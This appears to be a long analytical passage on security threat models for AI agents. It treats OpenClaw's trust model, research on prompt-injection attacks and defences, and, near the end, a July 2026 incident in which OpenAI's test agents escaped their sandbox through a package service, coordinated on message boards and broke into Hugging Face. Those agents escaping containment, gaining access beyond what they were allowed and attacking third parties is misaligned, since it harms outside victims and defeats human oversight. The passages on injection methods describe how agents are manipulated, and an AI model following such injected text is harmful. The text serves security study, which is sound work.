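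STRIDE has no obvious category for an agent that refunds the wrong order when nobody is attacking it, because Kohnfelder and Garg had adversaries in mind.

### Lists made for agents

Several organisations have since published guidance for agents. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web security flaws, released a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list begins with "agent goal hijack", which includes prompt injection, and ends with "rogue agents", which depart from what their owners intended. That last entry partly fills the gap in STRIDE. But a ranking of risks doesn't include a baseline, so two teams can work through all ten entries and still reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

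MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In February, MITRE (2026) used it to analyse four attacks on OpenClaw and reported seven techniques new to the catalogue. ATLAS records whether attackers have already used a technique or researchers have only demonstrated it. It describes what an attacker can do, but not whether the agent's maker or its owner should have prevented it. MITRE thinks the most dangerous attacks on such agents may be "high-level abuses of trust, configuration, and autonomy", which turn a product's features against its owner. A vendor that doesn't count the abuse of features as a vulnerability will miss many of these attacks.

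In January 2026, the American standards institute NIST asked the public for advice on securing agents. Its request covered hostile data that an agent reads, tampered-with models, and models that cause harm without any attacker. Security engineers often exclude harm without an attacker, as *AgentKernel* does with an agent's poor decisions. In February, a paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre dealt with the narrower problem of how an organisation identifies its agents and authorises what they do.

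The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, focuses more on who should be responsible for what. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work among model developers, companies that deploy agents, toolmakers, the sites that agents visit, and users. It recommends limits outside the model's reasoning, such as sandboxes and restricted tool access, because persuading the model does not remove them. It adds filters that try to recognise attacks as a further layer. The brief covers agents that people deploy for harmless purposes and leaves out attackers who use their own agents.

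The Frontier Model Forum's brief opens with the principle that agent security is a "shared responsibility", the phrase that LayerX's researcher used against Anthropic. Anthropic could have endorsed it too. The Forum also wants guidance to follow the layers that each party controls. That is more definite, but in the calendar case both Anthropic and the user could have added a confirmation step, and the brief doesn't settle who has to act when either party could.

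### How often the threat model is missing

Published research suggests that people often skip this step or do it badly. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences that applied machine learning to a security problem. More than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. Typically, the threat model left out attacks on the learning system itself, such as malware written to avoid what a detector looks for. A sample of 30 papers gives only a rough rate, but the problem is unlikely to be rare.

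*Chasing Shadows*, a 2025 study, examined 72 papers on language models and security for nine common faults, such as failing to identify the exact model tested. Every paper had at least one. Researchers had discussed only 15.7 percent of the faults in their own papers. Most of the nine faults concern data and evaluation, so the study is only indirect evidence about threat models, but it is quite good evidence that researchers seldom mention the assumptions that weaken their results.

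Product documentation is no more complete. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, recorded what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some of these companies presumably have careful but unpublished threat models, so an outsider who finds a flaw has to guess what those threat models cover.

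### One trusted operator

OpenClaw is an exception. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by late August 2026 about 388,000 people had starred it on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). It runs on the user's own devices and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, read and write files, browse the web and send messages in the user's name. A central program called the gateway connects the chat apps to the agent and controls what the agent may do.

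OpenClaw's *Security trust model* begins with its main assumption, that each gateway serves one operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, so people who might attack each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator, as in the Anthropic disputes. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read every conversation on the gateway, including other users'. This would be unacceptable in a hosted e-mail service, but it is consistent with a gateway having only one owner.

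The maintainers then list ways people misread this design. One is the belief that "prompt injection alone proves auth bypass", meaning that an attacker who fools the model has got past the login. Another is that a function for running code in the browser must be a flaw, even when the operator deliberately switched it on. The maintainers also list findings they close without action, including attacks that use only prompt injection and don't bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox, and any report that assumes hostile users on one shared gateway.

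Further down the same page, OpenClaw tells designers to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage when it is. This assumption is the reason for the decision to dismiss prompt injection. Someone who manipulates the model has only confirmed what the design already assumes, but has a finding if the manipulated model gets past something that was supposed to stop it. Rescorla and Korver treated compromised computers in much the same way. A protocol's author didn't have to prevent the compromise but could still limit the damage. Several research defences for OpenClaw also assume that an attacker may control the model.

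The maintainers apply this rule to their own bugs. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a guard meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. The guard relied on a list that the maintainers updated by hand. The list fell behind as they added settings, and a manipulated model could change the ones missing from it. This flaw became an official advisory. An attack could start with the same prompt injection that the maintainers dismiss on its own, but here it crossed a boundary they had promised to hold.

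In the substitution check, the injected text, the model and the altered settings stay the same, but the maintainers have never promised to protect those settings from the model. They would then probably reject the report under their rules, though the owner would be no safer. A project can therefore lower its vulnerability count by promising less. There is no sign that OpenClaw's maintainers set out to do this, and they have added many checks, but the possibility is a reason not to compare two products by counting their advisories.

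### "Nothing is out of scope"

OpenClaw also describes its security programme on a trust site, separate from its documentation. It promises there that "Nothing is out of scope", though a researcher whose prompt injection report was closed might reasonably disagree.

The trust site, though, uses "scope" to refer to components. Its promise appears above a list of the command-line program, the gateway, the phone and desktop apps, the website, the plugins, and ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons called skills. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* uses the word the same way, in a table that marks each component as included. The trust-model page uses "scope" for the situations that the product supports, and then excludes certain kinds of attack. A report of prompt injection in the gateway can therefore involve an in-scope component and still be excluded as a type of finding. In Chalmers's terms,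 the conflict is mostly verbal, and could be resolved by using "all components" on the trust site and "supported uses" on the trust-model page.

Some of the conflict remains after that change of wording. The trust site lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the risks that the threat model covers, and under "coverage" the maintainers promise to describe each risk, the current protections and the known gaps. They have promised only to consider and document these risks, though a reader could easily think they have also promised to fix them. RFC 3552 avoids this confusion by requiring authors to separate the attacks that a protocol resists from those it is known to be vulnerable to.

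### Does the agent ask first?

The two sites also disagreed about a simple fact, whether the agent needs permission before it runs a command on its owner's machine.

According to OpenClaw's trust site as of 30 May 2026, OpenClaw denied commands by default unless they were on an approved list, and asked the user about the others. Its trust-model page, as of 8 September, says the default for a trusted single operator is to run commands "without approval prompts". OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

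The default had already changed before either date. According to the release notes for OpenClaw 2026.4.2, from early April, commands on the user's machine now run in "YOLO mode" by default, without checking a list of approved commands or asking the user. The notes also mention updating the documentation to match, but nobody seems to have updated the trust site. By the end of May, the site had been out of date for about eight weeks, still describing a safeguard that new installations lacked.

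| Date in 2026 | Where OpenClaw described the default | What happened when the agent wanted to run a command on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Release notes for version 2026.4.2 | It ran, with no prompt |
| 30 May | Trust site | The user had to approve it, unless it was on the list |
| 8 September | Trust-model page | It ran, with no prompt |
| 25 November | *Exec approvals* | It ran, with no prompt |

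OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* has the most recent of these descriptions. The gateway's own machine and any device paired with it default to "full", so commands don't need to be on a list, and the setting for asking the user defaults to "off". Commands run inside a sandbox are refused by default.

The trust site also gave users a checklist for verifying their installation. One item was to check that command security was not set to "full" unless they intended it, but "full" has been the default since April. The site's roadmap also listed explicit approval for sensitive actions as a goal.

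This outdated web page matters more than most because the approval step determines whether a bad message becomes a command. Two careful people could have read different official pages in the same week, agreed on everything else, and disagreed about whether OpenClaw was safe for a relative to install. The disagreement would have come from a false belief that one of them got from the vendor, not from a hidden assumption in the usual sense.

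The release notes give no reason for the new default, but one can make a case for it. OpenClaw treats approvals as protection against accidents, not as a way to separate one user from another. People who answer dozens of prompts a day stop reading them, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a confirmation step which users click through may create only "the illusion of oversight". An agent that someone messages from a train is also much less useful if it waits for an answer before each step. The case against the default is that a single click was the only difference between Windsurf, which received a CVE number, and similar tools that didn't. Even an inattentive user may notice a request to run a command after asking only for a summary of a web page.

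OpenClaw's own advice is more cautious than its default. Its *Permission modes* page suggests "auto" for agents that write code. In that mode, approved commands run directly, an automatic reviewer judges most of the others, and a human gets the doubtful cases. The page reserves "full" for a trusted host that should skip the usual prompts. So the default makes sense only if the user's machine is such a host, and a new user hasn't decided whether it is.

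Elsewhere OpenClaw's *Security* says the product "ships with conservative defaults". This is fair if it refers to who can reach the agent. On an ordinary installation the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and in most chat apps a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. But the defaults put few limits on what the agent can do once it accepts a message. OpenClaw recommends this order of priority, with identity first, the agent's permitted actions second and the model last.

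The weak point is text from people who never message the agent. Someone who writes a web page doesn't need a pairing code. If the owner asks for a summary of that page, a trusted person's request brings a stranger's words to the agent, as happened with LayerX's calendar entry. Protection then depends on the model, the sandbox if there is one, and the command settings, which allow everything by default.

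Since August, users have been able to choose read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session, but OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* explains that existing sessions without one of these settings keep the earlier one after an upgrade. An owner therefore has to check the particular installation to find out whether its agent asks first, using commands that OpenClaw provides. A reviewer who writes "OpenClaw asks" or "OpenClaw doesn't ask" needs to give a version and a configuration.

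### What the written model settles

The maintainers wrote their trust model partly to cope with the volume of reports. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger counts 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 (57 percent) as invalid. He wanted a way to decide whether a report described a real breach or "OpenClaw doing expected OpenClaw things", and something concrete to cite when closing invalid reports.

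A written threat model clearly works for that purpose. When someone reports that plugins can execute code, the maintainers can cite a public rule, and the reporter can predict that answer before writing. Without the document, each report could reopen the question of what the product is for. Publishing the rule in advance also makes it harder to invent an exclusion for an embarrassing case, although the maintainers can still edit the page.

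The 57 percent is at most a ceiling on the share of reports that failed because reporters and maintainers started from different baselines, since many closed reports had other faults. Steinberger compares his situation to that of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers ended their bug bounty after receiving a flood of plausible reports that described nothing exploitable. Many such reports come from AI tools and get the facts wrong. The people who classified the OpenClaw reports were also judging their own product.

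The maintainers closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical, or 87 percent, and published the other 14. They closed 54 percent of the remaining 1,200. Steinberger concludes that the closer a report comes to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. Exaggeration probably explains part of this, since reporters gain more from a frightening title.

But a difference in baselines would produce the same pattern. His example "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution) describes one of the most severe kinds of flaw if outsiders can cause the commands, but no flaw at all if only the trusted operator can. Reports of this type get either the highest score or none, so many would be filed as critical and then be rejected. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to sort the 95 closed reports by the reason for closing them.

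MITRE's four cases show how the rule works on real attacks. In one, a single click on a malicious link gave an attacker control of the victim's machine. That vulnerability has a CVE number, as it should under OpenClaw's rules, because the attacker started with no access and got past the sandbox. In another, prompt injection from a web page made the agent run a script that planted lasting instructions for it. MITRE catalogues both as attacks, but under the current rules the maintainers could close a report of the second unless the researchers showed that the attack had bypassed a policy, a login or a sandbox.

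MITRE's table of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities also includes "No approval required for destructive operations", even when old, untrusted text has influenced the agent. OpenClaw's page lists nearly the same behaviour as not a vulnerability "by itself". That qualifier reduces the conflict somewhat, since MITRE is describing a combination. But the default settings combine a manipulable model with no approval step once the agent reads a stranger's text outside a sandbox.

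### Whether people use it that way

The trust model depends on the assumption that each gateway is controlled by one person or by one group whose members trust each other. Documenting that assumption doesn't guarantee that a particular installation meets it.

Early evidence suggested that this assumption was often false. MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet in January 2026. He could read the credentials for connected services from the configuration and give the agent commands through its chat window. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 21,000 publicly visible installations at the end of that month. Strangers could presumably control only some of these, because the gateway may still require a password or token.

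Under OpenClaw's rules, everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, so the owner of an agent left open to the internet had in effect made everyone online an operator. The software was working as documented, and the maintainers can fairly call the open port a set-up mistake. The owner would probably call it a security hole.

Who is responsible for the open port depends on how it came to be open. On an ordinary installation, someone has to change a setting to open it, and that person is then largely responsible. But OpenClaw notes that its container images, ready-made packages that many people use to run software on rented servers, accept outside connections by default, and it tells users to add a login. The researcher in MITRE's account gained full control of a container. If the January images had the same default, at least some of the owners may have been exposed without changing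 anything, and Raymond Chen's exception for insecure defaults would apply to them.

Nobody can turn these counts into a rate, because the total number of installations is unknown and GitHub stars are bookmarks, not installations. Twenty thousand exposed gateways would be less than 1% of several million installations, but 40% of fifty thousand. The counts are also from January, before most of the hardening that Steinberger describes.

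OpenClaw's users have changed as well. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that companies now run the product in production, and that most of the hardening deals with threats between multiple users, which most users never face. Version 2026.8.1 added roles for teams that share a gateway, and OpenClaw warns that these roles do not isolate hostile tenants from each other. The warning is correct and clear, but a company that gives forty employees different roles on one gateway may well start to rely on the roles for that isolation, especially after an employee has left on bad terms.

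Steinberger's dispute with *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper, is about the same assumption. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks and found serious failures. He objects that they gave the agents administrator rights and broad access to commands, switched off the guardrails and used no sandbox, then wrote as if ordinary users had the same setup. He adds that OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent", so people who share an agent with strangers also give them access to its tools.

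His point about the configuration would have been good in February, when, according to the trust site, the product still asked before running unlisted commands. By the time he made it, around the end of April, his own project had removed that prompt from the default settings, and users still had to turn on sandboxing themselves. Administrator rights remained a difference, but in prompting and sandboxing, a new user's agent was more like the researchers' agents than it had been when they wrote the paper.

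He and the researchers mostly agree about what happens when strangers can talk to a shared agent. They disagree about whether that is a normal way to use a product that operates in group chats. The trust model can't settle this, because it only specifies which uses the maintainers support. A survey of installations could settle it if it recorded how many people can message each agent and whether they would trust each other with shell access.

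## Prompt injection: is the model part of what must be trusted?

OpenClaw's maintainers tell designers to assume that someone can manipulate the model. Two 2026 papers that study OpenClaw seem to disagree about whether the model must be trusted. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, put the model inside the trusted computing base. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* treats it as "a completely untrusted component". Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the papers mean different things by "the model".

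### Weights and outputs

A language model consists of weights, a large set of numbers fixed during training, and inference software that uses them to turn text into more text. We can trust that nobody has tampered with the weights without trusting every output, because the output also depends on what the model has just read. Similarly, a working calculator can give the wrong total if a stranger enters the prices.

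Deng and colleagues trust the agent's core program, the hardware, the operating system, the cryptography, the inference software and the weights. They therefore exclude attacks that poison the weights, extract the model, or optimise text against the model's internals. They still include prompt injection through web pages, files and other outside content, so their threat model allows for an intact model that follows a stranger's instructions. They also include malicious plugins and users who try to break out of their own session on a shared system.

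*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* assumes that attackers know the agent's source code and default settings, and can reach the agent through a chat channel or through the skills, files and websites it uses. It also assumes that they have no direct access to the host machine and that the process for pairing a user with the agent is secure. It excludes attacks on the web page for managing the agent. The paper assumes the model may output anything, so protection depends on the software around the model working correctly.

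| Question | *Taming OpenClaw* | *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* |
|---|---|---|
| Can a web page steer the model? | Yes | Yes |
| Can one user of a shared agent attack another? | Yes | Yes |
| Might someone have tampered with the weights? | Assumed not | Makes no difference, since protection must hold for any output |
| Can the attacker get at the host directly? | Assumed not | Assumed not |

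Under the substitution check, if Deng and colleagues stopped trusting the weights, their verdict on a web page with hidden instructions would stay the same, because they never relied on intact weights to prevent that attack. Trust in the weights matters for a model with a back door, such as one that leaks files whenever it reads a certain phrase. That attack is outside their threat model, whereas the operating-system approach is supposed to limit it like any other bad output.

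### What the researchers did with OpenClaw

Deng and colleagues demonstrated several attacks. A web page made the agent print the attacker's text and drop the user's task. A malicious skill silently replaced a legitimate one. A false rule planted in the agent's memory made it refuse harmless requests in later sessions. A chain of individually harmless steps used up the machine's resources. In another case, with no attacker, a routine security check ended with the agent changing the firewall and locking everyone out.

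These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers also propose five layers of defence, which vet plugins, filter incoming text, protect memory, compare plans with the user's wishes, and confine the agent's actions. A table shows which layers are meant to cover each of fifteen threats, but the paper reports no success rates for attacks against the finished defence.

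Ten of the fifteen threats are marked as covered by only one layer, which is awkward for a paper that argues against relying on single defences. Prompt injection is one of the ten, covered only by the input filter. However, the last layer follows the "assume breach" principle and is marked as covering data theft and arbitrary code execution, so a fooled agent should still meet a barrier. Researchers who trust the weights therefore still design their last layer for an agent that has already gone wrong.

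*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports measurements from sixteen attacks on each of four agents, with up to three attempts per attack. A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded events such as writes to protected files, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agents' own reports of what they had done.

| Agent | Description | Successful attacks out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
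| OpenClaw | The original, with default settings | 16 |
| NemoClaw | Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw in a container | 11 |
| IronClaw | A security-focused rewrite | 7 (4 others did not apply) |
| Nanobot | A deliberately small agent | 7 (1 other did not apply) |

Many of these attacks involve little deception. For example, to test whether an agent protects its configuration file, the researchers send it a message asking it to change the file. This makes sense under a compromised baseline, where the question is what stops an agent that is already willing to carry out the attack. A score of sixteen out of sixteen therefore doesn't measure how easily the model is fooled.

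Eleven of the sixteen attacks come from someone who has already paired with the agent. OpenClaw's rules count such a person as a trusted operator, so its maintainers could dismiss most of that score as expected behaviour. But in one of the eleven, OpenClaw replaced parts of its own program on request and ran the altered version after a restart. This is a problem for Deng and colleagues, who assume that adversaries cannot compromise the program. In a default installation, an injected instruction that steers the agent equally well could presumably make the same kind of change.

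The main experiment used Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from seven to six on IronClaw and from sixteen to five on OpenClaw. The researchers conclude that the choice of model has "negligible impact on a substantial part of the attacks". That conclusion fits the IronClaw results but is hard to reconcile with the OpenClaw results.

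The choice of model clearly mattered on OpenClaw. The default installation had few barriers outside the model, so most of the attacks that failed did so because the model refused them. But a determined attacker would probably succeed with more than five attacks, because the researchers, to save money, did not rework the OpenClaw attacks that GPT-5.5 refused.

Deng and colleagues don't measure how well their layers would protect against a fully compromised model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* doesn't measure how often a stranger's text fools an uncompromised one, and its researchers didn't build the agent they recommend. The closest test of their advice is NemoClaw, which puts an OpenClaw agent inside a container. The container stopped five attacks involving the agent's code and settings, secrets stored on the machine, and access to arbitrary websites. It didn't stop the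 agent from messaging outsiders or telling one user another user's secrets, because the agent already had the access it needed to do both.

### The argument for distrusting the model

One argument for leaving the model out of the trusted computing base is that it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Ordinary computers had a similar problem with malicious code disguised as data. Operating systems reduced it by marking areas of memory as either writable or executable, but no widely adopted equivalent exists for language models.

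The next premise is empirical. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* infers from the large literature on attacks that making models resistant to them "seems infeasible in the foreseeable future". If so, and if the agent handles sensitive data, that data has to stay protected even when the model is fooled.

The paper's comparison of the model to an operating system's user has a weak point. An operating system can deny users the files they don't need, but an e-mail assistant needs to read and send e-mail. An attacker who gets the assistant to forward a private message has used only permissions that its job requires. A designer who distrusts the model must therefore either remove useful abilities or find a way to check whose wishes each action serves.

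### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Defenders can make the model harder to fool, through training, careful prompts and filters, or they can limit what happens after someone fools it, and many do both. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted text apart for the model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent so that certain attacks cannot work, whatever the model does.

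*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a detailed example of limiting the damage from prompt injection. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward the plumber's latest invoice to her accountant.

1. A planning model reads her request and no outside text. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest e-mail, picks out the invoice, looks up the accountant in her contacts and sends the file.
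2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line.
3. When a step requires someone to understand the e-mail, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return the kind of value requested, such as the name of an attachment.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
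5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow an address from the user's contacts but require her approval for one taken from an e-mail.

If the plumber's e-mail contains a hidden order to send every invoice to a stranger, the planning model never reads it. The second model reads the order but cannot send anything, and the program has no step that would carry it out.

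The labels matter when the attacker changes the data but not the steps. If the user had asked the agent to send the file to whatever address the plumber gave, the program would match her request, but an attacker could still choose the recipient. The policy can catch this because the address is labelled as coming from the e-mail.

This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling e-mail and booking travel, CaMeL solved 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system solved 84 percent. Part of the loss comes from the design, because the planner can't base its plan on text it hasn't seen. For example, refusing LayerX's request to check the calendar and "take care of it" would have stopped the attack, but it would also annoy a user whose calendar contained only harmless entries.

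CaMeL still has a trusted computing base. The interpreter must work, and somebody must write suitable policies. The user's request must contain only her own words, because the planner will treat any text she pastes from a stranger as hers. The second model can still make mistakes or be manipulated, so the accountant might get the wrong attachment. Some information can also leak indirectly, for example through the number of times a program contacts a website.

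The planning model is part of that trusted base too. If it had a back door, it could write a stranger's address directly into the program, and the interpreter would probably treat the address as the user's choice. Much like Deng and colleagues, CaMeL relies on intact weights but not on what a model produces after reading a stranger's text. The same model can therefore be trusted to plan but not trusted once it has read such text.

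### Twelve defences against two kinds of attacker

Whether hardening the model could be enough depends partly on who tests it. A fixed attacker uses a prepared list of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier systems. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps adjusting the attack based on the results.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. They relied on prompts, training, filters or a secret check. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

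Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2 percent for fixed attacks to 96 percent for adaptive ones. PIGuard, a filter, did comparatively well, but it still let through 71 percent of adaptive attacks.

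How often attacks on MELON succeed depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a hidden substitute task, and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76 percent of the time, and those who knew the design succeeded 95 percent.

Nasr and colleagues assume a strong attacker with ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defence holds, not how much effort it takes to break. Their rates above 90 percent are too pessimistic for a stranger who e-mails an assistant, sees no score and perhaps gets only one try. But anyone can download OpenClaw, practise on a private copy, and send only the message that worked. For that attacker, the fixed-attack figures are too optimistic, even if the victim's set-up differs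 a little from the copy.

Both sets of numbers can be correct, because they apply to different attackers. Nasr and colleagues themselves think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. A company that advertises the 1 percent figure without saying who was attacking leaves out the assumption the figure depends on.

The input layer in Deng and colleagues' proposal includes a small model that classifies incoming text, much like the four filters Nasr and colleagues tested. Adaptive attackers got past three of those filters more than 90 percent of the time. Excluding attacks on the model's internals doesn't avoid the problem, because the automated search used against the filters needs no access to the model's weights.

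None of the twelve defences limits what a model can do after a successful injection, so the study is not evidence for or against CaMeL. Five of the study's researchers also worked on CaMeL. They know the subject well but may favour that approach, so it would be useful for other people to attack CaMeL's policies and interpreter as hard as the study attacked these defences.

### Eight percent or fifty

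Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, shows how much the number of attempts matters. In one test, the agent operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and extra safeguards switched on. The attack succeeded 8.0 percent of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 50.0 percent when the attacker had 200 attempts to refine it.

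The 50 percent figure is the share of goals for which at least one attempt worked, with a limit of 200 attempts per goal. It therefore measures something different from the first percentage.

If every attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which is 49 percent for eight attempts and 53 percent for nine. The chance that all 200 attempts failed would be about one in 17 million. Yet the attacks failed on half the goals, so the attempts cannot have been independent with the same chance of success.

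The simplest explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. Suppose half are impossible and each attempt at the rest has a 16 percent chance of success. The average success rate on the first try is then 8 percent, and the cumulative success rate levels off at 50 percent. It would reach nearly 50 percent within twenty attempts, after which more attempts would gain the attacker almost nothing.

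The surviving goals may still be achievable. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a goal that 200 independent attempts failed to achieve could still have a success rate of up to about 1.5 percent per attempt. All the attempts also came from one automated tool, Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan. Its results would also level off if it kept returning to the same few ideas, even if a person could think of a better one. Nasr and colleagues compared people with their automated search on a selection of cases. The search succeeded in 69 percent of them, and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

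The sample was probably small as well. Every 200-attempt figure in that table is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were fourteen goals and that the attacker reached seven. With so few goals, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The 200-attempt figure without the extra safeguards is lower, at 42.9 percent, but the difference would be only one goal, so it is no reason to think that the safeguards helped the attacker.

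The same model looks very different in other settings. These are Anthropic's results for Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards, using the updated ones for the browser:

| Where the agent worked | Attempts allowed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, extended thinking | 200 per goal | 0.0% of goals |
| Coding, standard thinking | 200 per goal | 5.0% of goals |
| Web browser, standard thinking | 10 per scenario | 0.51% of scenarios |
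| Computer screen, extended thinking | 1 | 8.0% |
| Computer screen, extended thinking | 200 per goal | 50.0% of goals |

Someone who uses the model only for programming could reasonably call it robust and be reasonably contradicted by someone who lets it operate a whole desktop. They would need to compare the settings and attackers they have in mind before arguing about the model.

### Newer models

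Later models have generally resisted prompt injection better than earlier ones. Anthropic reports an improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and says that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June, in coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, compared with 2.09 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8.

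In OpenAI's figures from August, failure rates depend heavily on how the attack reaches the model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. When attackers hid instructions in material the agent processed, its failure rate averaged 3.77 percent, about 75 times as high. Two related models, Terra and Luna, averaged 3.32 and 2.94 percent on these indirect attacks. OpenAI measured these rates in its own test environments, so they are not the probability of a break-in at a customer's company.

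We also can't work out from 3.77 percent how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about eighteen attempts, but the Sonnet 4.6 results show that this calculation can be badly wrong. VentureBeat compared four developers' reports from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic had published how success grows with repeated attempts.

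Newer models have come out since the summer, including those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that resists a hostile user may not resist a hostile web page.

Even a low rate leaves some successful attacks. At Luna's 2.94 percent, an agent that met 1,000 hostile documents like those in OpenAI's tests would follow the malicious instructions in about 29 of them. That may be a nuisance if the agent can only draft replies for its owner to read, but even one successful attack may be unacceptable if it can make payments without asking.

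## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what was assumed about containment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had sent them instructions. The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked.

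OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing dangerous security work. Safety during the test therefore depended mainly on the sandboxes and the people watching them.

### From a stray file to a break-in

Most of the public facts come from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, which covers April to July. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI limited the researchers' analysis to 7–13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript it read dates from 7 July or later. METR did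 not check OpenAI's claims about earlier months, so the first half of the timeline below relies on OpenAI's account.

The sandboxes used for ExploitGym had no direct internet connection. Agents got software packages from an internal service that fetched them from outside.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package service, the first known case |
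| 8 May | An agent whose task needs online files tries to reach them through the service and fails |
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
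| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic knocks the service out. Staff discover the break-in and rebuild the service |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials online and shares them |
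| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face, and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to connect its agents with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident |

People have put the number of agents in the incident at hundreds, more than a thousand, or tens of thousands. All three figures can be right because they refer to different groups. METR found that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the total was 20,000 (OpenAI withheld the exact number), 6 percent used the board and 3.5 percent took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that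 OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but with fewer safeguards.

The message counts differ for a similar reason. The board held about 1.2 million entries, but agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, so the entries make up only a little over 70,000 messages and files.

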